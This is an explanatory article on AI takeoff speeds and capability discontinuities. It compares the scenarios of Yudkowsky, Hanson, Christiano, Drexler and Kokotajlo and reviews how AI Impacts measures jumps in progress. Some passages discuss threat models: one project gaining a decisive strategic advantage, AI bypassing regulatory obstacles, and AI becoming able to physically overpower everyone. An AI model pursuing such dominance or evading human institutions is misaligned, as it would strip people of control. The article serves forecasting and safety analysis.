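# Hardware and capability discontinuities in AI takeoff scenarios

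## What takeoff and discontinuity mean

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, together with its effects on the world. Nobody has observed one. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will improve in steps small enough to follow or whether a single advance will put it far ahead of the earlier trend. People who expect such a jump, or discontinuity, mostly expect it to have one of two causes. Computing hardware may be available before anyone has the software to use it, or the software may suddenly become much more capable.

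Suppose that a test scores AI systems on a scale where 100 points is human level, and that the best system today scores 50. If progress is steady, the best score rises by 10 points every year, reaching human level after five years and 200 points after fifteen. If progress accelerates, the score might rise by 10 points in the first year and then by 50% more each year than the year before. It would pass 100 in the fourth year and 200 in the sixth, without a sudden jump. If progress is discontinuous, the score might rise by 10 points a year to 80, and then a new system might score 250 in the fourth year.

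An observer could have used three years of scores to predict the steady curve almost exactly and the accelerating curve roughly, but not to predict the system that scored 250.

### The main terms

Saying when a takeoff starts requires a definition of "human level". The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tries to map the key hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The project uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. Its 2021 post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines HLMI as machines that can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people perform, or can learn them quickly by human standards. The machines may do this individually or together, so a large collection of specialised programs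 would qualify if together they covered these tasks.

The project uses "high-level machine intelligence" instead of more familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level machine intelligence" or "transformative AI", because many readers take those terms to carry assumptions about the nature of intelligence or about advanced AI that not everyone accepts. The post does not list the assumptions, but one may be that advanced AI will be a single system with a single general faculty, as "AGI" suggests. Using that term would prejudge the question against people who expect AI to arrive as a collection of separate services. "High-level machine intelligence" refers only to the work machines can do and leaves their design open.

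Surveys of AI researchers use other thresholds, and their forecast dates mean little without the definitions behind them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and asked most of its respondents about a weaker threshold, machines that collectively outperform the median paid worker on more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks.

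Full AGI is one system that can do every cognitive task a human expert can. This is a demanding definition, and "AGI" on its own has no settled meaning. *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI development, defines it as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the range a human can cover. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains, which is close to HLMI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher bar and describes an intelligence that no single person has, comparable to large groups of top experts combined. HLMI and full AGI need not arrive together,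 because machines could do almost all human work for years while no single system could do all of it.

Superintelligence is the end point of a takeoff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI that is good at AI research produces better AI, the better AI does better research, and each round takes less time than the last. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for a loop so strong that the rate of progress "approaches vertical over a large range", which excludes an ordinary speed-up of research. A period of slower growth could come between the arrival of HLMI and the explosion.

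Much of the interest in the shape of the curve comes from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to dominate all others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, because when capability rises in small steps, the runner-up is only a small step behind. The MTAIR post agrees that one project would presumably reach a discontinuity first, but adds that even smooth progress could leave only a few projects at the front if the fixed costs of building HLMI are high enough to keep competitors out.

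### Counting a jump in years of progress

Calling an advance "sudden" compares it with an expectation. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to measure this comparison. The researchers choose a metric and collect its past values. They extend the earlier trend to the date of the new advance, work out how many years of progress at the earlier rate the advance delivered, and subtract the years that passed. In their example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

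Because of this subtraction, the measure shows no discontinuity if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once. The field has only caught up with its trend. AI Impacts records jumps of at least ten years and counts those of a hundred years or more as large.

Its example from AI is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list ranked chess programs by having them play thousands of games against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts saw a discontinuity in this record in 2007, worth a little over five years of progress at previous rates. The list's year-end figures give the same result. The best program's rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. It then rose 303 points in 2008, to 3238, which is 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends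 in chess AI*, a later and fuller study, dates the jump to 2008 and gives its size as four years, which is about what you get by subtracting the year in which the jump took place.

Even this small jump came from both hardware and software. The association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. An analysis quoted by AI Impacts found that the average program on the list gained 120 points then, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jump on other rating lists. On that reckoning, the new software accounts for about 180 points, or about three years of earlier progress before the subtraction, and hardware accounts for the rest.

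The broken curve from the beginning has a larger discontinuity. The score had been rising by 10 points a year, then went from 80 to 250 in a single year. At the earlier rate, that 170-point gain would have taken 17 years. It took one, so the discontinuity is 16 years.

### What the number depends on

The discontinuity is sixteen years only if the earlier trend was a straight line. The scores before the jump were 50, 60, 70 and 80. Growth of 17 percent a year would have produced 50, 58, 68 and 80, and on a noisy test nobody could tell the two trends apart. At 17 percent a year, going from 80 to 250 would take a little over seven years, so the discontinuity would be about six years, too small for AI Impacts to record. Its researchers choose between straight and exponential trends by judgement and lean towards exponential ones in ambiguous cases. They also start a new trend when a period of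 faster growth seems to have begun, but not because of a single surprising point.

Real data can be just as sensitive to the choice of trend. The steamship Great Eastern was far larger than earlier ships, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially. If growth was hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size. AI Impacts therefore separately labels a jump "robust" when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

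Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity also depends on the metric. For a new cotton gin, a researcher could track the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries, and a jump in one may not appear in another. Nuclear weapons are the starkest case in AI Impacts' collection. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives for energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in cost-effectiveness, though on weak evidence.

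The difficulty is greater with AI because there is no agreed scale for capability. A comment on the MTAIR model, attached to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, gives a deliberately cartoonish example in which ten times the computing power raises a future language model's accuracy on a prediction test from 99 to 99.9 percent. The smaller model can plan a day ahead and write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Economic usefulness jumps enormously even though accuracy follows the existing trend exactly. Most evidence on how AI improves with more computing power consists of measures like accuracy. The MTAIR model treats intelligence, capability and usefulness as roughly one quantity, which is an acknowledged simplification.

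AI Impacts excludes metrics that start from zero. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, no number of years at that rate would have produced the scooter, so the discontinuity is infinite, as it would be for every new product. The number of full AGI systems will also go from zero to one if anyone builds one, but that doesn't show whether its abilities are far beyond those of earlier systems. Researchers can measure that with a metric that has a history, such as the share of paid tasks that machines can perform. The method needs at least two earlier data points to extrapolate a trend.

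### Smooth progress can still be too fast

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "discontinuity" to mean a very large and very sudden jump, caused by improvement much faster than the previous trend implied. It says the jump need not be a mathematical discontinuity. Debates about takeoff seldom depend on the mathematical sense, in which a curve is continuous, loosely speaking, if one can draw it without lifting the pen. Other authors use the word in other ways.

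AI capability could grow without a discontinuity and still grow too fast for people to respond. Suppose that capability doubles in one year, doubles again in six months, again in three months, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand and take just under two years. The last five, a 32-fold gain, take 22 days, and the tenth takes 17 hours. Every step fits the pattern, so an observer who recognised it early could have forecast the whole course. But a parliament or a company board would experience those last three weeks as one event. AI Impacts says that in an intelligence explosion, each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one from a human point of view.

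A discontinuity can also occur without a fast takeoff. A jump equal to twenty years of progress on a slow-moving metric may change very little in the world, and if growth then returns to its old rate, people have time to adapt. The MTAIR model therefore treats a discontinuity around HLMI and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. Either can occur without the other, and the best-known takeoff scenarios differ in which of them they include.

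### Takeoff and timelines

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when some important kind of AI will arrive, and takeoff is the pace and shape of what happens around and after that date. Sarma and colleagues describe takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, while the MTAIR project uses the growth rate of the world economy once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has matured. Under either description, a late arrival can be combined with a fast takeoff, such as HLMI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later, and an early arrival with a slow one, such as HLMI in 2029 followed by twenty years of gradual improvement.

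A change in timelines is not by itself evidence about takeoff. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the corresponding 2022 forecast. That shift does not show how far or how fast AI would advance after reaching HLMI.

Timelines and takeoff affect each other. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecasts both, and its December 2025 update put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant part of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, which is an assumption about feedback. In the MTAIR model, a short timeline suggests that few breakthroughs remain, so each covers a larger share of the distance and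 the last is more likely to be a jump. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolating a trend presupposes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A forecaster who dates HLMI this way has therefore assumed that no jump will come before it.

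## The main takeoff scenarios compared

### Yudkowsky's "foom" and Hanson's reply

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a takeoff that would be both fast and local. He wrote that one AI system would become far more intelligent than anything else in the world in weeks or hours rather than years. The takeoff would be local because the rest of the world would stay much as it was. The system could then produce technology that people would need decades to develop. Yudkowsky called this "foom", and others call it a hard takeoff.

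The scenario depends mainly on an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that this process should either peter out, because improvements stop leading to further improvements, or explode. Progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had said he couldn't predict the course of a takeoff in numbers, so he could not rule out one that lasted six months. Yudkowsky replied that you can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path. His reply assumes that only a narrow range of returns would produce a pace people could follow. Another commenter disputed that, pointing out that in the simplest equation for self-improvement the growth rate can take any value, and no particular value separates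 slow from fast.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the prediction with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools each useful for improving the others. The company keeps its main improvements to itself, uses each better tool to make more tools, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he saw no reason to worry about a small team of AIs doing the same.

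Hanson's closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to computer professionals. By Hanson's account, Engelbart understood what was coming in more detail than almost anyone and led a skilled team for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

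Hanson also listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead of the others. These include unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier (cumulative advantage), and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Competitors stay closer together when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they have to buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but put most weight on cumulative advantage and on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

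Engelbart's failure is weak evidence on this point. His tools helped people think, but people still did the thinking, at the speed of human brains. An AI that did the research itself would remove that limit. Yudkowsky also thought that one large mind would outperform many small ones. He argued that a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read every paper in the field and can connect their contents directly. If he is right, a large community has a smaller advantage over a single project than Hanson supposed.

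Hanson expects very fast growth, though his own scenario is often called a slow takeoff. He has argued that machine intelligence could double the world economy in months, and he mainly has in mind whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes him saying that he never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. He disputed the claim that one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a broad range of tasks.

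Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. This is compatible with an economy that doubles in months, because technology that arrives piece by piece from many inventors can still produce very fast growth once it is mature.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test

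The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to go from an AI system roughly at human level to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to AI Impacts, his book *Superintelligence* describes three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to respond and researchers time to test each new system before the next.

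A takeoff of three weeks falls between his moderate and fast classes. Deciding when a takeoff begins and ends is a more serious difficulty. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and AI may pass human experts in some fields years before it does so in others.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

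Suppose world output starts at 100 and in the following years is 110, 128, 155, 200, 300 and 630. It doubles over the first four years, from 100 to 200, before it first doubles within a single year, from 300 to 630. This series passes the test, so the takeoff is slow. Now suppose output goes from 100 to 103, 106, 109, 112 and then 250. It more than doubles in the last year after growing by only 12 percent over the previous four, so this series fails the test and the takeoff is fast. Output also more than doubles over the four years from 103 to 250, but that interval does not count because it includes the one-year doubling.

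Even without a jump in AI, the economy may not double over four years before it first doubles within one, which is the test for a slow takeoff. A calculation published with *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the takeoff is still slow. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubled the economy, and ordinary growth in human output supplied the rest of the doubling.

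If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of human output. Over the previous four years, AI has added about 50 percent to the economy, and human growth of around 3 percent a year is not enough to complete a four-year doubling. The takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output has followed one steady trend throughout. The test measures how steeply output rises, not whether there is a discontinuity.

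Christiano expects a slow takeoff by this test, though he has put the chance of a fast one at about 30 percent. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would change the world almost as much. He expects AI that brings perhaps 50 percent growth a year to come years before AI that brings 100 percent. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed.

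Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this picture in writing. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. He thought the economy would most likely grow at about 5 percent a year, with no period of 30 percent or 3,000 percent growth, until everyone died within seconds.

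Part of his argument was that institutions would limit AI's effect on output. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little. Similarly, an AI might be able to drive cars but be unable to get permission to put them on the road. He therefore expected output to stay on trend until some AI was capable enough to bypass these obstacles altogether.

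This is a good objection to using output as a measure of AI capability. Two people could agree on what AI will be able to do in each future year and still disagree about the outcome of Christiano's test, because one of them expects companies and regulators to move faster. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the 2021 post from the MTAIR project, also acknowledges that slow politics and regulation could lengthen doubling times or cause periods of stagnation while AI progress accelerates. But Christiano's forecast is partly about what the world will be like when the most powerful systems arrive, and output is evidence about that.

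### AI services, a continuous takeoff with a winner, and no takeoff

The engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of specialised services, such as circuit design, translation and writing software. He calls this scenario Comprehensive AI Services. He thinks these services will do each task better than any single general system could, and will do so before such a system exists. AI would still help improve AI, but through the whole collection of services and the people using them, much as today's technologies help improve one another. Drexler treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help.

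The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described a continuous takeoff in which one project still wins. This can happen because a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability when progress accelerates. Suppose that two projects follow the same curve, six months apart. While capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time later shrinks to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable, even though neither project has jumped above its trend.

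However, the follower may not stay six months behind. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists several factors that affect the gap. Laggards catch up more easily if copying a successful project is easier than making the original discovery, or if AI systems can readily trade improvements to their code. The leader keeps its advantage if it guards its innovations, or if it can spend its profits on more computing hardware and gain a lot from it. Faster growth would probably favour the leader, according to the post, because AI research would speed up more than the human institutions that might otherwise help rivals keep up.

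In the last scenario there is no takeoff. The MTAIR post describes a sceptic who expects no intelligence explosion and no discontinuity, with world output doubling over years or longer. This covers a wide range of views. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so a sceptic who expects it to double every five years still predicts far faster growth than today's. A stricter sceptic expects no great acceleration at all, and can point out that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet. Both kinds of sceptic can accept that people will eventually build superintelligence, but they deny that its arrival will transform economic growth.

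### The scenarios side by side

The table combines the comparisons by Rice and the MTAIR project. Rice uses "critical threshold" to mean the level of AI capability at which the decisive phase begins. Question marks show where Rice was unsure. The last row comes from a more recent discussion. The table omits Bostrom's classes because the length of a takeoff does not determine the answer to any of the four questions.

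| Scenario | Large changes before the critical threshold | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | One dominant project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: foom | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano: "slow" takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo: continuous takeoff with a winner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson: fast, widely shared growth | Yes | MTAIR: No; Rice: No? | No | No |
| Drexler: AI services | Yes | No? | No | No? |
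| Sceptic: no takeoff | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Smooth, short takeoff (2024) | No | Yes | No | Not stated |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion. Rice quotes Christiano saying that an explosion seems very likely to him and that he accepts most of Yudkowsky's arguments for it. The two disagree about what happens before it. Christiano expects AI capabilities to rise steeply but continuously, with many projects and much of the economy taking part, while Yudkowsky expects them to jump before AI has changed the world very much.

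Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about the last column. Both expect AI to bring extremely fast change, but much of their debate was about whether one project could outgrow everyone else. An explosion would not necessarily allow that. The MTAIR post points out that progress could accelerate uniformly, so that no project gets a chance to pull ahead. That kind of explosion would be compatible with Hanson's claim about sharing, although he may not expect one.

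Hanson's entry for the explosion is the least certain in the table. The MTAIR project lists it as "No", but also says he expects output to double every few weeks or months. Rice puts a question mark after "No" because Hanson's remarks about rapid growth sound much like Christiano's scenario. Most of the difficulty comes from the definition of "explosion". The MTAIR project requires growth that keeps accelerating until it is nearly vertical. Hanson describes economic history as a series of growth modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time much shorter than the last. An economy that settles into doubling every month grows very fast, but its doubling time is no longer shrinking, so it isn't exploding under the MTAIR definition. Under a looser definition, in which AI greatly speeds up progress, Hanson's answer would probably be yes.

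Rice also asks whether Hanson and Christiano make different predictions, or whether Hanson has only added claims about how AI will be built, such as that it will consist of many separate modules. The MTAIR table gives one testable difference, which is that Christiano's doubling times keep getting shorter while Hanson's level off. An observer might need to see several very short doublings before they could tell which scenario was happening.

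"Discontinuity" also means different things in the two comparisons. Rice uses it to mean that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. The MTAIR project uses it to mean a jump above the earlier trend, excluding jumps caused by self-improvement. Under Rice's definition, a discontinuity almost guarantees a dominant project, which may be why Rice finds Kokotajlo's combination strange. Rice comments that a project with a decisive advantage but no large lead in AI could probably use that advantage to create such a lead soon afterwards. The combination is less odd under the MTAIR definition, because a project can build up a large lead without departing from the trend. Rice also notes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind and that his row should be split.

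The two comparisons agree on most entries, but they are not independent, because Rice edited the MTAIR post. Both also summarise other people's views, and Rice is openly unsure about Drexler's.

The last row shows a combination missing from both comparisons, drawn from comments on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). One commenter considered a software-only intelligence explosion that arrives soon and that nobody deliberately slows down, and with low confidence did not expect global growth to reach something like 25 percent a year before AI was already very superhuman. Another comment predicted a smooth, short takeoff before 2029. Together these views describe a largely untransformed economy, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, but without his sudden jump in capability. By Christiano's test, such a takeoff would be fast, because AI that is useful but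 not yet superhuman would have too little time to double the economy.

### Why "slow" misleads

A "slow" takeoff can reach superintelligence before a "fast" one. Suppose superintelligence would take human researchers ten more years working alone. In a smooth takeoff, AI starts to help along the way. Researchers might work at that pace for four years, twice as fast for the next two, and four times as fast for the last six months, finishing in six and a half years. In a sharp takeoff, AI helps little with research until the final breakthrough, so the work takes the full ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with two curves of AI progress. The "slow" curve is higher at every point when the two are overlaid.

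Yudkowsky rejected this comparison in his reply to Christiano. He argued that when superintelligence comes within reach depends on what you believe about how intelligence scales. In the example, both worlds need the same ten years of research. But someone who expects a sharp takeoff may believe that one missing idea would be enough and that somebody might find it in five years, in which case the sharp takeoff would come first. Yudkowsky thought that people who predicted slow takeoffs usually also expected more years to pass after 2021 before AI had large effects. The smooth path is faster if the amount of work left is the same, but people who disagree about takeoff often also disagree about how much work is left.

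The word also suggests more time than Christiano had in mind. A commenter on the 2024 post recalled describing his scenario as the industrial revolution a hundred times faster, which would take a year and a half if the industrial revolution took 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected it to take longer, perhaps five to ten years, which would still be very quick for a change on that scale.

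The 2024 post warns that policymakers could mistakenly take "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, as its author long did. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". The author also accepts "continuous" and "discontinuous" but doubts that people will keep using such long words. Readers could vote on these and other pairs, including "long" and "short", "predictable" and "unpredictable", and "economic" and "atomic".

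Several commenters objected that "smooth" and "sharp" don't indicate how long a takeoff lasts. One supposed that an AI able to transform the economy would need 3 × 10³³ computing operations and superintelligence would need 10³⁴. If nobody could afford either amount for decades, both would arrive late, but they might come only a year apart because the second needs only about three times as much computing. Progress would be smooth, the timeline long and the takeoff short. Another commenter complained that "smooth" and "soft" suggest ordinary people would have time to understand and control what was happening, when a smooth takeoff could seem very abrupt to them.

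Others wanted names for different features of the scenarios. One commenter proposed distinguishing an "economic" takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy, from an "atomic" one, in which it becomes able to physically overpower everyone, and asking which will come first. By this commenter's account, both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect an atomic takeoff eventually, but Christiano thinks an economic one will probably come first and Yudkowsky thinks it might not. Another commenter preferred to ask whether the takeoff is concentrated in one project or country or distributed across many, because that is why speed matters to most people. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in 2008.

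One commenter defended the old terms by comparing driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight arrives later but is still faster. The commenter argued that a "slow" takeoff is likewise slower because its curve is less steep, and that new words won't help people who are confused about the underlying ideas. The commenter later accepted that "fast" causes confusion when people are discussing how soon AI will arrive.

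Some participants wanted to replace the paired terms with numbers, because "slow" might mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. A forecaster can instead name a starting point and an end point and estimate the time between them. One person suggested writing three numbers for the years until transformative AI, fully human-level AI and superintelligence. Counting from mid-2024, they gave 1.5/1/0.5 for themselves and 4/2/0.1 for a friend who is a researcher. The numbers get smaller, so each must be the wait after the previous stage. On that reading, the friend expected superintelligence in just over six years instead of three, but only about five weeks after human-level AI instead of six months.

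## Jumps to human-level machine intelligence and jumps to full AGI

AI capabilities could jump at several points, which a timeline of three milestone dates wouldn't show. A jump could take AI to human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can collectively do almost all human information-processing work. It could also come between HLMI and full AGI, when a single system can do all the cognitive work of human experts, or after full AGI, as AI moves toward abilities far beyond any person's.

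### Each jump without the others

Suppose that machines can do 40 percent of office work and that this share has risen by one percentage point a year. Then a new training method lets specialised programs learn most of the remaining jobs within months, raising the share to 95 percent. AI has jumped to human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but not to full AGI, because no single program can do everything. The programs might keep improving at the old pace for decades.

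In a world of separate AI services, like the one Drexler expects, the jump could come after HLMI, with the arrival of full AGI. Over thirty years, companies might build services for translation, bookkeeping, circuit design and other tasks until they covered almost all work. HLMI would arrive so gradually that nobody could date it. A laboratory might then suddenly produce one system that could do all of this work, along with the odd tasks for which nobody had built a service. The economic effect could be small, because the services already did most of the work. If the specialised services were better at their own tasks, as Drexler expects, many customers might not switch. The new system would matter much more if the leftover tasks had been slowing down all the other work.

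Finally, HLMI and full AGI could both arrive gradually, and an unexpected discovery could then take AI far beyond human ability. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways a jump from HLMI could happen. The first HLMI may overshoot and appear far above the threshold, perhaps passing all the thresholds in one step. Alternatively, spare computing hardware may let its owners scale it up at once.

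The MTAIR model includes only a jump to HLMI and a jump from it, and doesn't treat full AGI separately. It may not need to if generality comes by degrees. In an online discussion of Christiano's views, one participant suggested that progress would change character once a system could pursue goals of any kind, learn whatever it needed and design better AI. Christiano expected future systems to learn much faster than today's and to learn more complex things, but he saw no reason why the ability to learn should be discrete rather than increase gradually.

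If a definition requires AI to do "every" task, AI will meet it on the day it gains the last missing skill. Christiano asks whether much else will change that day. One reason it might is that people can be the slowest part of a process even when they do very little of it.

### The last tasks

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours. If AI does 90 percent of it instantly and the person does the rest at the old speed, the job takes 10 hours, which is ten times faster. At 99 percent, it takes one hour, or 100 times faster. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the job instantly, the job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster, which is a case of Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at 100 percent, when no human work remains to limit the speed. The speed then depends on how long the AI takes and on anything else the job needs.

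Smooth progress in *f* can therefore produce a leap in output. Suppose AI would need one hour for the whole job and its share rises by ten percentage points every year, starting from zero. After five years the job goes about twice as fast as at the beginning, and after nine years about nine times as fast. After ten years AI does the whole job, and it goes 100 times as fast.

Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend line, as it did for the Great Eastern. A straight line through the first nine years of speeds puts the last step 99 years ahead of trend. An exponential curve puts it just under nine years ahead, which is too little for AI Impacts to record it as a discontinuity. Someone who tracked AI's share of the job and knew the formula would have predicted the last step exactly.

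HLMI requires machines to do almost all work, but not all of it. People might still do 5 percent of a job at that point, which would limit the speed-up to 20 times. The largest gain would come later, when people did none of the job. Full AGI would remove the human share of cognitive work, but so would a collection of separate services that together covered every task.

It also assumes that *f* is a share of working time, but few published figures measure that. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that as of November 2026 its AI, Claude, had written more than 90 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Programmers also spend time deciding what to write and checking it, so this does not make Anthropic's software development ten times faster. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human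 labour. If a workday of each were worth the same, the agents would be doing 85 percent of the work and the organisation would be getting 6.7 times as much done. But agents may need more time than a person for the same result, and they may do work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that AI's abilities are growing smoothly. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US Department of Labor classification. The researchers examined whether AI abruptly masters narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves") or improves continuously across many tasks ("rising tides"), and found mostly rising tides. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and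 more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient.

Those success rates are not shares of a job that the AI can take over, because people don't know in advance which results are wrong. Suppose a person has to check everything, which takes a tenth as long as doing the work, and redoes whatever failed. The job then goes 4.5 times faster at 88 percent success and 7.7 times faster at 97 percent. If people knew which results were wrong without checking, the speed-ups would be about 8 and 33 times, a fourfold difference in output from nine percentage points. The speed-up cannot pass ten times until people stop checking, and when they do so depends on their trust in the AI as well as on its ability.

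Some delays in AI research don't come from human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 of which are spent waiting for test runs. If AI does 90 percent of the work in the other 80 hours, the project takes 28 hours, making it 3.6 times faster. If AI does all of that work, the project takes 20 hours, making it five times faster. Automating the last of the human work therefore speeds up the project further, but doesn't cause a leap.

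People can also reorganise a job around what AI can do. If the last ten hours of human work on a consulting project are meetings, and clients agree to replace most of them with written reports, the human part might fall to two hours. The project would then go 50 times faster than it originally did, without any further improvement in the AI. Reorganisation like this brings some of the gain forward, leaving less for the end. But it takes time. If AI's share of the work rose from 90 to 100 percent over ten years, most firms would have reorganised before the end, but few would have if the rise took six months. The reply is therefore weakest in the fast scenarios, where the leap would matter most.

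### Three senses of "discontinuity"

AI Impacts, the MTAIR project and Rice would classify some of these events differently. AI Impacts looks for a break in a trend, whatever its cause. The MTAIR project looks for a large, sudden gain that does not come from self-improvement. Rice looks for one project suddenly ahead of all others combined.

In a hypothetical case, the share of office work that the best AI systems can do rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 80 percent. A year later, a company releases a system that can do 95 percent. Its staff found a better training method, and a rival that made the same discovery is already testing an equally good system. AI Impacts would count 15 years of progress in one year and record a 14-year discontinuity. The event would also fit the MTAIR definition, because human researchers made the improvement. It would not be a discontinuity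 in Rice's sense, because the company has no lead over its rival.

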